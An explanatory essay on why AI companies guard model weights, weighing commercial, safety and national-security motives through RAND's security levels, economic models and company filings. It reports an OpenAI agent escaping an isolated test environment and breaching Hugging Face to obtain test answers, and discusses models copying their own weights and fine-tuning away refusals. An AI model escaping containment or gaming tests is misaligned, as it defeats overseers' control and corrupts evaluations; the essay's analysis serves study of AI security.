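# Do commercial motives explain why AI companies guard their model weights, and what follows for trust in their safety claims?

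## What model weights are and why their protection is disputed

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of a long list of numbers, which engineers call its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies keep the weights of their best models private and spend heavily to prevent theft. They argue that a stolen model could help criminals or hostile governments mount cyberattacks or build weapons. Critics reply that the weights are also the companies' most valuable asset, and that a company indifferent to public safety would guard them just as closely. The dispute affects trust in the companies' many other safety claims, few of which outsiders can check. If the companies cite the danger of theft as a pretext for protecting their business, their other safety claims may also be commercially motivated.

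### What a thief gets

A model's weights are numbers that produce nonsense when training begins. The training program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its output with what it should have produced, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this until the output improves. All the abilities the model gains are stored in the weights, in a file that takes up terabytes for the largest models.

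*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on this file because it combines everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the training methods. RAND's researchers cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By December 2026 the strongest models cost billions, including staff and computing infrastructure, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

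Someone who copies the file skips all of that. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, said in an interview that the thief would also need some knowledge of machine learning, and called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with the work of producing the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

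The thief also escapes supervision. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's machines, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut them off, but a stolen copy runs on the thief's machines. With a little further training, known as fine-tuning, a thief can also remove the refusals of dangerous requests that developers train into their models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies reason to be careful. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft. But RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and points to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

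### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, from deceiving an employee to a military takeover of the building. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money and time, and defined a security level to match each class.

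| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
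| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed attackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND words its definition of SL5, the highest security level, more weakly than the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop their attackers, or most of them, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system does this.

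The experts also estimated how often each class of attacker would succeed at each route. RAND published the answers as bands of probability, and a handful of them show how the odds shift with the attacker's resources:

| Step in an attack | Amateur | Syndicate or insider | State, standard operation | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
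| Finding a flaw in machine-learning software | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reading secrets from a machine's power use or emissions | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These figures are rounded expert judgements, since nobody has a count of real attempts. Each covers one step by one attacker, and most thefts would take several steps. They apply to a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defences, so "over 80%" is not an estimate of a foreign government's chance of stealing OpenAI's weights. However, an attacker who fails can try again, which raises the chance of eventually succeeding.

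A calculation in Nevo's interview shows why limiting access is such a large part of SL3. Suppose 50 people can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure that each of them won't leak. If their loyalties are independent, the probability that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one leak.

The measures up to SL2 are mostly good industry practice. SL3 requires more, but RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it down into 262 controls that a company could implement within six to 12 months. SL4 reduces productivity and relies on specialised hardware. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published since then, is a first attempt to write down its requirements. The experts disagreed most about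 these upper levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought that no system would ever seriously hinder a top state operation. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at SL3 or slightly below it.

### Other ways for a model's abilities to spread

A company can lose much of what it has built even if no one steals its model weights. In distillation, a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can also send a closed model many questions and train its own model on the answers. The rival's model then gains some of the closed model's abilities. Guards and encrypted storage don't prevent this, so the developer has to limit or screen what customers ask.

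Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods by which a company trains and runs its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 study, argues that stolen weights give a thief a capability that is ready to use, while stolen methods let a thief build generations of new models, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Methods are also far harder to guard, because an important idea may be short enough to pass on in conversation, whereas weights take up terabytes and are awkward to smuggle out.

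In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Nobody can take such a release back, and anyone can strip out the safeguards. Open release also lets researchers study the model and people with little money adapt it. After a break-in in July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM, to extend its investigation, because safeguards on commercial models usually block the questions such work involves (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation*, 2026).

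Open models also limit how much a thief can gain by stealing a closed model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Both the owner's commercial advantage and the extra danger from a stolen copy come largely from that lead, which is one reason why commercial and safety motives for guarding weights are so hard to tell apart.

### Three explanations for guarding weights

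The simplest explanation is that companies guard their weights as valuable property. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation and assumes that companies have always had a commercial reason to protect them. When RAND (2024) announced the study, Nevo said that AI security had until recently been "primarily a commercial concern". A company with only this concern worries that rivals could sell the same ability for less, and worries less as the model ages and customers move to a newer one.

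Companies may also guard weights to prevent external harm, meaning damage to people outside the company. A model's age matters much less for this purpose. Nevo agreed that stolen weights might lose their value in a contest between countries once a better model appears, but a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so when it is outdated. External harm also includes loss of control, in which an AI system acting against its developers' wishes might copy its own weights to outside machines, where nobody could switch it off. Restrictions on data leaving the network help prevent this as well as theft. This worry has become less hypothetical since the Hugging Face break-in, which was the work of an OpenAI agent that escaped what the company had described as "a highly isolated environment", according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. The agent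 was seeking the answers to a test rather than its own weights, but it still broke containment from the inside.

The third explanation is that guarding weights protects America's lead over China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected that within a few years AI systems would be able to do AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. If China copied such a system, it could run the same automated research, and America's lead would vanish. He argued that this lead also mattered for safety, because a country one or two years ahead has time to slow down and get dangerous systems under control, while a country one or two months ahead has to race. On this view the weights of GPT-4 hardly mattered, but work on security had to start early because defences good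 enough for its successors would take years to build.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on its assumptions. A stolen automated researcher is of little use to a state without the chips to run many copies of it, but he thought China might well build more computing capacity than the United States. He also assumed that an American lead is the safer outcome, which not everyone will accept. He considered algorithmic secrets a more urgent problem than weights, and predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was right, because successful spying leaves little public trace.

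Aschenbrenner, however, accused the companies of treating security as an afterthought. He thought they did so because a lab that adopts a measure slowing it by 10% may fall behind its competitors, even though the country as a whole would gain if every lab accepted the delay. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, similarly complains that the labs operate like ordinary technology firms when the government should treat them as strategic assets. He also reports the opposing view, common among the labs and their lobbyists, that companies already have strong reasons of their own to avoid both catastrophe and Chinese dominance. The national-lead argument therefore explains very well why a government would want the weights guarded, but less well why a company would pay to guard them.

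Several of these explanations can be true at once. A pharmacy locks up its opioids because they cost money, because stolen opioids kill people and because the law requires it. Encrypted storage likewise protects weights from both a competitor's spy and a terrorist, whatever the company's reason for using it. A company's investors, security engineers and safety researchers can also support the same security budget for different reasons. The fact that a company guards its weights therefore fits every explanation about equally well. Evidence about motive has to come from cases where different motives would lead to different decisions, such as whether to protect an old model that no longer earns money but could still help someone make a weapon, or whether to pay for a defence that costs more than the company itself stands to lose.

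### Motive, effect and credibility

Disputes about weight security often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is why a company protects its weights, and the relevant evidence includes its internal documents and any choices that involved a sacrifice. The second is whether the protection reduces risk, which people can investigate by attacking the defences and by asking what a thief would have done with the model. The third is whether to believe the company's other statements, and the useful evidence is its record and whatever outsiders have managed to check.

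A company that cares only about revenue and reaches SL3 will stop a criminal gang as well as a conscientious company at SL3, and better than a conscientious company at SL2. But neither company's security shows whether its published tests are accurate, such as tests of a model's usefulness to bioterrorists. Theft hurts both the owner and the public, so their interests in weight security largely align. Their interests can conflict over test results, because honestly publishing an alarming one can delay a product. Protecting weights well is therefore weak evidence that a company will be honest when honesty hurts profit.

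Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a self-interested motive as a refutation. AI companies may well gain when legislators believe that a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, but the claim is true because fine-tuning can remove them. Bengio and colleagues, who had full discretion over their report, say the same.

Self-interest changes how much a statement is worth as evidence. After someone makes a claim, the odds that it is true equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: the probability that the speaker would say it if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would say it if it were false. Suppose a company would call its weights secure with probability 0.95 if they were secure and 0.90 if they were not. The ratio is about 1.06, so a listener who began at 50% ends at 51%. The listener has learned almost nothing from the statement,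 but has no reason to believe the opposite either. An awkward admission can be much more informative. In 2024, Aschenbrenner noted, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its protection of weights was at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, which a company would be unlikely to say to impress customers.

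## Economic theory: how much security a profit-seeking company would buy

A company that cared only about profit would still pay to protect its model weights, because theft would cost it money. Economic theory gives a rough idea of how much it would pay, which is a useful baseline for arguments about motive. If a company spends far more than that, or buys protection that earns it nothing, profit alone doesn't explain the spending.

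### The Gordon–Loeb model

Much of the later work on this question starts from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models a company with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or, in this case, a file of weights. The company loses λ if a thief gets the file. The probability that someone tries to steal it is t, and the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company adds no further security is v, the vulnerability. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company cannot change t, so they combine it with the loss as L = tλ. Spending z on security lowers the probability that an attempt succeeds from v to S(z). Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum makes theft impossible.

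The company then has two costs to add up, the expected loss that remains after it has spent the money and the money itself. It chooses z to make the total as small as possible:

S(z)L + z

The simplest version of the model uses S(z) = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a given sum buys. Differentiating the total with respect to z and setting the result to zero gives:

vαL/(αz + 1)² = 1

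The left side is the expected loss that the next dollar prevents, and the right side is the dollar. Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

If vαL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the company spends nothing.

Because of the square root, multiplying a large loss by 100 multiplies the best spending by only about ten. With this version of S(z), the best spending never exceeds 25% of vL, the expected loss without extra security. With either of the two broad families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, it stays below 1/e of vL, or about 37%. A profit-seeking company therefore leaves some risk in place deliberately, and a gap in its defences is not by itself a sign of carelessness.

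### Private loss and external harm

A worked example shows what happens when most of the damage from a theft falls on other people. Suppose v is 0.4, α is 0.1 per $1 million, and an attempted theft is certain, so that L is the loss if it succeeds. These inputs and the losses in the table are invented. For a loss of $10 billion, vαL is 0.4 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 400. The square root is 20, so the best amount to spend is (20 − 1)/0.1, or $190 million, and the remaining probability of theft is 0.4/20, or 2%.

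| Loss taken into account | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Nothing | 40% | $8 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | 20% | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $190 million | 2% | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $1,990 million | 0.2% | $2,000 million |

Suppose the company's own loss would be $10 billion and the total loss, including harm to others, would be $1 trillion. The company would spend $190 million on security and accept a 2% risk. Someone who counted everybody's losses would spend $1,990 million and accept a 0.2% risk. The extra $1.8 billion would prevent $18 billion of expected damage, so society would gain far more than the security cost. But the company would save only $180 million of that, so it would pay $10 for every $1 it saved itself. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and factory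 pollution is the textbook case.

The first row of the table applies to old models. Suppose a company would lose only $20 million if someone stole a model it has retired. On these figures, the company has no commercial reason to spend anything more on guarding it. If the model could still help someone do $10 billion of damage, the public would want about $190 million of protection. Because of this gap, how a company treats its old weights is a useful test of its motives.

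The figure of $1 trillion takes the model beyond its intended range. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume a company is indifferent between a gamble and its average result, and few people are indifferent when the stakes are that high. They note that a company that disliked risk would spend more. The finding that the best level of spending rises with the loss is more reliable than the specific amounts, because it holds under all their assumptions about S(z). Making companies pay for the damage would narrow the gap, but a company cannot pay out more than it has, so even under a strict liability law its spending would not reflect all the damage from the worst outcomes.

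A company can also spend more on security than the public benefit justifies. If a thief would settle for any leading model, better security at one company may send the thief to another. That protects the first company but benefits the public much less.

Profit can therefore explain why a company would spend even hundreds of millions of dollars on security. It doesn't explain why a company would buy enough security when a theft would harm outsiders much more than the company itself.

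### Defences that come in large pieces

The model so far assumes that a company can buy security a dollar at a time. That is reasonable for staff training or checking who has access to what. But to stop a state-backed attacker, a company may need to redesign its hardware, its buildings and the way its researchers work before it gets much benefit. Gordon and Loeb conclude that if fixed costs of this kind are large enough, the company buys no security.

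In another invented example, the choice is all or nothing. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing the weights, and the cheapest defence that makes any difference costs $5 billion and cuts that chance to 10%. A company with $10 billion at stake would save only $4 billion in expected losses, so it would not buy the defence. If the theft would do $1 trillion of damage in total, the same defence would save $400 billion in expected damage. A company with more than $12.5 billion at stake would buy it out of self-interest. Defences against states could therefore appear suddenly as models become more valuable, without any change in how much their owners care about the public.

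Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, S(z) = v^(αz + 1), supports the same conclusion. Under these functions, protecting very vulnerable information is so expensive that the company does best to give up on it and spend its money on moderately vulnerable information. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, the company invests only when the vulnerability v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. An AI company's weights are probably moderately vulnerable to criminal gangs and highly vulnerable to a top-priority state operation. A company following its own interest might therefore defend itself well against the gangs and accept that the state will get in.

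In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish reached a similar judgement from experience. He had worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He thought companies' existing incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he stressed that this was not a careful estimate. He also cited RAND's view that some of the necessary research could take five years.

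If the guess is anywhere near right, it is a very large sum to justify commercially. A third of a $30 billion annual budget is $10 billion. Under the 37% rule, spending that much would be justified only if the company expected to lose more than $27 billion a year to theft without it. The rule assumes no large fixed costs, but even where the rule doesn't hold, no company would gain by spending more than its whole expected loss.

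Ladish worried more about competition than about the cost of security. Like Aschenbrenner, he expected a company that pays for strong security to fall behind rivals that don't. Even if a few companies paid for it, a thief could steal from one that hadn't. He proposed a partnership with government, which can screen staff and test defences with its own hackers. Money and motivation may still not be enough. According to Ladish, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property for the F-35 fighter, and China stole many of the plans by starting with less secure contractors.

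Strong security also requires restricting access to models, which has drawbacks that do not show up in the security budget. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that a company cannot give many people, or many AI systems, broad access to its newest model without greatly increasing the risk of theft. Restricting access slows both product development and safety research. Safety researchers have few general theories to work from, so much of their research consists of experiments on the most capable model available, for instance to see whether monitoring catches it misbehaving.

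This makes weak security harder to interpret. A company might allow wide access to its model because it wants to ship products faster, or because its safety researchers need the model. Even a company that cared only about the public good would stop tightening security once further restrictions blocked research that would have prevented more harm than the added protection. Exceptions to the security rules are better evidence of a company's motives. If it turns away safety researchers on security grounds while giving product teams free access, commercial motives are the more likely explanation.

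### Restricting access more than society would want

Economic theory predicts that a company will invest too little in protecting its model from thieves. The company can also restrict legitimate users too much, keeping the model closed to protect revenue when the public would be better off with wider access.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory's decision about whether and how to release an AI model that is useful to both attackers and defenders, such as one that is good at finding software flaws. The laboratory can keep the model on its own machines, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Theft enters the analysis only as one way for adversaries to get a comparable model while the laboratory withholds its own. They can also distill the laboratory's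 model, develop their own or use a foreign release.

The laboratory in this model chooses the policy with the highest value of:

U = π − χJ

Here π is the profit from a policy, J is the total harm that follows from it, with future harm discounted, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. A laboratory ignores harm if χ = 0 and treats every dollar of harm to anyone as its own if χ = 1.

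This can lead to too much restriction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that keeping the model closed brings a profit of $10 billion and harm of $8 billion, while releasing it openly brings a profit of $8 billion and harm of $5 billion. Harm can be higher under restriction if well-funded attackers soon get a substitute but hospitals and volunteer software maintainers do not. A laboratory that bears 10% of the harm values restriction at $9.2 billion and release at $7.5 billion, so it restricts. With all the harm counted, restriction is worth $2 billion and release $3 billion. The laboratory would choose release only if it bore more than two-thirds of the harm.

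Commey lists what a company gains from controlled access: subscription revenue, dependent users, data about usage and control over the products that others build. The company keeps these gains even if the restriction doesn't delay any attackers. It can therefore sincerely believe that restriction is safer and still be a poor judge of whether it is, because it would profit from that belief even if it were false.

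With the labels swapped, the same example shows how a profit-seeking company can release too much. Publishing weights can win over developers, undercut a competitor's paid product or make a company's model an industry standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Meta's case for its open Llama models was partly commercial, and Commey notes that the company acknowledged it would benefit from wide adoption. Cloud providers can make money whether weights are open or closed. A company seeking profit may therefore favor either secrecy or release, which is one reason the dispute over open-weight policy is not simply between selfish companies and public-spirited ones.

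Whether restriction is excessive depends on how quickly each group finds a substitute. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43, so withholding gives the adversaries an advantage. The best policy in that case is to give defenders a head start and then release the model openly. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, permanent control was the best policy in 18% of cases. That share fell to 8% when Commey used narrower ranges for the assumptions and rose to 32% with wider ones. Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures don't estimate how often control is right in the real world. But the results show that a company cannot justify restriction just by pointing out that its model is dangerous.

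Because adversaries can also find substitutes without theft, the earlier calculation should count as external harm from stolen weights only the damage that would not have happened anyway. Commey's adversaries find substitutes at a baseline rate of 0.95 a year. If theft accounts for 0.20 of that 0.95, perfect weight security would reduce the rate to 0.75 and raise the average wait from 1.05 years to 1.33, a delay of a little over three months. Commey also cites July 2026 tests of cyber skills by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

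A delay of a few months may matter greatly if defenders use it to repair software, or if a thief could do something irreversible in the meantime. But the shorter the delay, the smaller the gap between private and public interests. If the total loss attributable to theft were $40 billion instead of $1 trillion, the best spending in the earlier example would be $390 million, which is about twice, rather than ten times, what the company would choose for itself. Anyone who says that companies badly underinvest in weight security is assuming that closed models are, or soon will be, well ahead of open ones in some dangerous respect.

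### What competition and regulation do to safety spending

A company's customers may also push it towards safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one AI provider whose model several competing firms build into their products. In one example, a travel agency will pay for a safer chatbot because bad legal advice about cancelling a booking would damage its reputation. Both the provider and the firms can spend money on safety training, and accidents become rarer as they spend more. The formula relating spending to accidents has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's.

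Competition generally makes each firm invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. However, stronger competition can reduce total safety spending, because firms with lower profits have less to gain from each improvement.

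The provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but no firm wants to be the one that pays for an improvement its competitors will also get. The provider has to bargain with each firm over fees and recovers only part of the value it creates, so it may invest less in safety than the firms would collectively be willing to pay for.

Tsoy then adds regulation. A minimum safety standard for the finished products changes nothing if the market already meets it. A higher standard raises total safety investment, and the provider never responds by investing less. Audits of the provider's own model work similarly. Overly strict standards can cause firms to abandon the technology or the provider to leave the market. Higher fines for accidents raise spending on safety but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both at public expense.

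A less intuitive result is that safety does not change if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, because the provider charges higher fees. New liability increases safety when spending can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business smaller and less profitable, and investment may fall.

These results depend on the assumptions. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and cites an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues in which weak regulation reduced safety. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller, repeated errors that more training data can reduce.

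That exclusion matters for trust in AI companies. A travel agency notices when its chatbot embarrasses it, and can switch providers. It has much less reason to pay extra for defences against a foreign intelligence service, because a stolen model would mostly harm people with no connection to the agency or the provider. Customers do worry about their own data, and protecting it may also protect the weights to some extent. Still, market pressure gives more reason to trust a company's claims about everyday reliability than to trust its claims about rare disasters. A binding security standard could help with the disasters, since it would remove the competitive disadvantage for careful companies that Ladish described.

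### Does better security encourage racing?

Better security might also do harm by making it more profitable to build powerful AI quickly. Peter Jordan presents this argument in *Hot Take*, a short forum post, by comparing two extremes. If anybody could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. In his argument, each improvement in security makes racing more attractive.

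Security also makes losing the race worse. A government can tolerate coming second if it expects to be able to steal the winner's model, but not if it expects to be locked out. It may also assume the worst about a rival's progress once its spies can no longer see it.

Jordan gave evidence against his own argument. He thought governments could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies, which should have deterred investors, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building AGI. One likely reason is that the owner of a stolen model loses only part of its value. The owner still has the weights, customers and computers, while the thief needs its own computers and may be unable to sell the model openly. Investors may also expect security to improve before the most valuable models exist.

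The argument is stronger for some security improvements than for others. Suppose that a theft would wipe out the full $10 billion that the model in the earlier example was worth to its owner, an assumption that is generous to Jordan. Reducing the probability of theft from 40% to 2% raises the expected prize from $6 billion to $9.8 billion. A further cut to 0.2% raises it to $9.98 billion, an increase of less than 2%. The company would buy the first improvement for its own reasons, and that improvement is the one that encourages racing. The further security that the public would want adds hardly anything to the company's incentive to race.

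The numbers could be different between states. If a rival intelligence service now has an 80% chance of stealing a decisive model, and SL5 would reduce that to 10%, the chance of keeping the model from the rival rises from 20% to 90%, and the expected value of winning becomes 4.5 times as high. The racing argument is therefore most serious for SL5, the level of security that companies are least likely to buy on their own.

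There are good replies even there. Situational Awareness argues that a secure lead leaves time for caution, though this works only if the leader actually slows down. Ladish's reply, which doesn't depend on the leader's restraint, is that plans for keeping advanced AI under control require caution from whoever runs the system, and a group willing to steal a model is unlikely to be especially cautious with it. Jordan himself accepted that the case for security is much stronger if misuse is the main worry, though he added that very poor security might deter companies from creating dangerous capabilities.

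The risk of racing is therefore a weak reason to leave weights unprotected, particularly against criminals. It is a better reason not to treat security as proof of caution, because a company racing to build the most powerful model also has a strong reason to protect its weights. To show that it wants security in order to reduce danger, a company would have to use its lead in a way a racing company would not, such as delaying a model until the defences were ready.

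### What each motive predicts

The three explanations for guarding weights imply different patterns of spending, although all predict strong protection for a new and valuable model. The motive of preserving a national lead is harder to classify as commercial or non-commercial, because a company may pursue that lead out of conviction or to win government contracts.

| Motive | Amount | Timing | Targets |
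|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting valuable property | Until the next dollar saves the company less than a dollar; large defences only when the company's own loss justifies them | Strongest while a model earns money or is ahead of its rivals, then declining | Competitors, criminals, disloyal employees and customers who distill the model; states only if stopping them pays |
| Preventing external harm | Above the commercial level, including defences that lose money | In place before a dangerous capability arrives, and kept up after the model retires | Anyone who could do great damage with the model, including states and terrorists, and escape by the model itself |
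| Protecting a national lead | Enough to keep a rival state out, probably with public money | Years ahead of the decisive models, with less concern for old ones | Foreign intelligence services, with algorithmic secrets guarded as closely as weights |

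## What companies tell the public, investors and courts

A company that spends heavily on security has to explain the spending to people with different concerns. Legislators and the public mostly ask about danger, and investors ask about money. A court hearing a theft case needs to know who owned the stolen information and how well the owner guarded it. Comparing the company's explanations is useful because they might contradict one another if safety were only a pretext.

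### Public statements

In December 2023 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half of his time thinking about how to protect one file, the weights of Claude. He said Anthropic was much more concerned about non-proliferation, meaning keeping powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and hostile states, than about the file's value as intellectual property, though he knew that some people saw that value as the reason.

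Clinton ranked two motives without denying that the weights were valuable, and outsiders cannot check his ranking. A company that cared mainly about its property would have wanted its security chief to give the same answer, so his answer is weak evidence of what motivates the company.

He also agreed that the open-weight models of the time did not pose the biggest risks. Mistral had just released a new one for anyone to download, and William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat it was "too late" to worry about leaks because model weights were already public. The non-proliferation argument therefore depended on models that did not exist yet. Nevo, discussing the RAND study with VentureBeat, thought it plausible that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. The property explanation did not depend on a forecast, since Claude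 was already on sale. Protecting weights might well take up half of a security chief's time whether the company was preparing early for dangerous future models or protecting its main product.

Two months earlier, before a British government summit on AI safety, OpenAI had said it was investing in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The phrase comes from voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the White House in July 2023. The companies also agreed to treat the unreleased weights of their most advanced models as "core intellectual property". The White House wanted the commitments for the sake of safety, and used the protection of valuable property as the standard. Although "proprietary" sounds more commercial than Clinton's answer, it doesn't show that OpenAI had a more commercial motive than Anthropic, which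 accepted the same wording.

OpenAI said in the same post that it shared these weights only with Microsoft, its technology partner. Customers sent their requests to machines that OpenAI or Microsoft controlled. Every extra organisation that holds the weights gives thieves another target, so OpenAI accepted some risk of theft for the sake of a business partnership. However, Microsoft also supplied the computers on which OpenAI ran its models, and OpenAI could hardly have used those computers without putting the weights on them.

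Meta's position was odder because it also gave weights away. It had promised to restrict its unreleased frontier weights to staff who needed them for their jobs. The weights of its first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and in July Meta published those of Llama 2 for anyone to download. A company that guards a model's weights and then publishes them is protecting its right to decide whether and when to release them. It may use the time before release for safety tests or marketing. Non-proliferation can explain the secrecy only for models that Meta might decide never to publish.

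In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would restrict access to a model with critical risks to a small number of experts and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Every company limits what it will spend on security, but Meta was unusual in acknowledging this in a safety document.

Google and xAI have given safety reasons for guarding model weights in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that someone with a model's weights could remove its safeguards. In a February 2025 revision, it added that one company's security would do society much less good if other developers did not take similar measures. In August 2025, xAI said that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It also described its measures against distillation as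 a way to prevent proliferation. These documents are about safety, so they would probably contain safety reasons whatever other motives the companies had.

### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic described its risks to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that hackers could access information about its finances, its models and other intellectual property, as well as users' personal data. It said that the attackers might be insiders or work for a foreign state, that somebody could take a job at Anthropic under a false identity, and that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data.

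RAND's researchers had considered similar attackers, but this list includes the models alongside accounts and customer records as company assets. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that insufficiently safeguarded AI systems could also pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if someone misused, replicated or weaponised them. Anthropic added that a safety incident could bring regulation and damage its reputation, and so "adversely affect our business". A prospectus lists risks to the value of an investment, so even a threat to humanity has to appear there as a threat to the company.

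When a stolen model hurts outsiders, its owner can also lose customers and face stricter rules. In the earlier worked example, a company with $10 billion at stake would spend $190 million on security. If it also expected a theft to cost it $10 billion through public anger and new regulation, the most profitable amount to spend would rise to about $273 million. This is still far below the $1,990 million that the public would want, but the extra spending would look like concern for others. Anthropic also warned that an incident with any company's advanced model could harm the whole industry, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want its rivals to protect their weights too.

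Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. If so, the victims of the worst accidents would go largely uncompensated.

Investors have also had notice that Anthropic may spend money on other people's safety. It is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. On the cover of the filing, Anthropic states that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This makes it easier for the directors to defend spending more on security than would be most profitable. But the duty does not require them to spend any particular amount, and only stockholders can sue to enforce it, not other people who fear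 the consequences of a theft.

Statements in a prospectus deserve more weight than remarks in an interview, because buyers of the shares can sue over a materially misleading statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The same law encourages companies to list many risks, since they can get into trouble for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but rarely for including one that doesn't. SEC staff may also ask for fuller warnings while they review drafts, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains, so some of the wording may reflect a regulator's questions. A warning about theft is good evidence that the company thinks theft is possible, but readers can infer little from it about how likely the company thinks theft is, or which consequence worries the management most.

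The length of the risk factors in a company's prospectus is also a poor measure of how much it worries about stolen models. Anthropic's take up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, while those of SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, take up 38 of more than 250, or about 15%. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, and different lawyers wrote the two documents, so the difference could have other causes.

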